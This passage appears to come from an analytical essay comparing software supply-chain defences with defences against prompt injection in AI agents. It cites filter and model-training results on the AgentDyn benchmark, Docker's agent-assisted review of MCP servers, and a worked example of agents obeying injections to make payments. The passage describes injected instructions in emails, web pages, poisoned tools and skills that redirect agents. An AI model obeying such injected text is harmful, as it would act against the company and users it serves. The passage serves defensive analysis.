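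Lockfiles and bills of materials can't detect a harmful instruction in live data. Each email is new, so there is no approved version to compare it with. A mail server that delivers a hostile message has the same code and fingerprint as the day before. The proposal explicitly excludes attacks that arise only from how the model interprets text at runtime.

Filters that inspect incoming text struggle to tell malicious instructions from useful ones. In AgentDyn, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded with the ProtectAI filter, but the agent completed no tasks, even without attacks. With PromptGuard2, the agent completed 60% of tasks without attacks but only 20.8% under attack, because the filter discarded whole replies, including information the agent needed. Even so, 27.2% of attacks succeeded.

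### Protecting a few hubs or every agent

For packages, the evidence favours protecting the hubs. He et al. simulated malicious updates across a network of 1,566,434 npm packages and 7,873,239 dependencies. The attacker compromised one of the 1,000 packages that could affect the most downloads. Without defences, an average attack affected 1.93% of all npm downloads.

The researchers then assumed that the maintainers of a few important packages pinned their dependencies, reviewed every update and immediately adopted the harmless ones. This worked best when the chosen packages were heavily downloaded and lay on many dependency paths.

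| Packages defended | Reduction with direct dependencies pinned | Reduction with all dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 75.8% |

The approach in the last column would require npm to let packages pass their lockfiles on to users. It would also give the maintainers far more updates to review. Even so, persuading 100 teams to do this work is more realistic than persuading every npm developer. The earlier simulations of vetting npm's maintainers also supported concentrating on hubs.

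The results depend on the assumptions that reviewers catch every malicious update and that malicious releases stay available for a long time. He and colleagues cite an earlier study's average of 209 days, but npm removed the malicious versions of axios in under three hours. A waiting period like Dependabot's could protect users from an attack that short as effectively as a review would.

Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, uses a form of coordinated pinning for its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins servers to exact versions of their code and reviews each update before accepting it. Two AI coding agents look for risky changes, and people make the final decision. One review can protect everyone who installs that server from the catalogue. But the reviewing agents read code written by strangers, so they need protection from prompt injection too.

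This approach can work against tool poisoning and malicious skills when reviewers can read the text before anyone installs it. Its coverage would be limited because even the most-used skills account for a small share of dependencies on skills. It works much less well for instructions in emails and web pages, since reviewing a mail server's code does not vet the people who send the mail.

But all of that text passes through the model, so training a model to resist injection is also a way to protect a hub. Li and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with this kind of training. It completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10% and 11.9% for the original model. The gain in resistance may be larger than the difference in attack success rates, because a model that rarely gets far with its task has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's.

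A better model can protect every agent that uses it, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do once an injection succeeds. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each with a 20% chance of obeying an injection during a year. Fifty of them can make payments, but only ten need to.

| Protection | Agents expected to obey an injection | Of these, able to make payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 |
| A model that cuts the chance to 2% | 20 | 1 |
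| Payment tool removed from 40 agents | 200 | 2 |
| Both | 20 | 0.2 |

The better model prevents far more injections, but removing the payment tools prevents most of the payment fraud without taking away anything the company needs. The benefits multiply when the company does both. If attackers later found wording that the new model reliably followed, all 1,000 agents could become vulnerable again at once, but 40 of them would still be unable to make payments.
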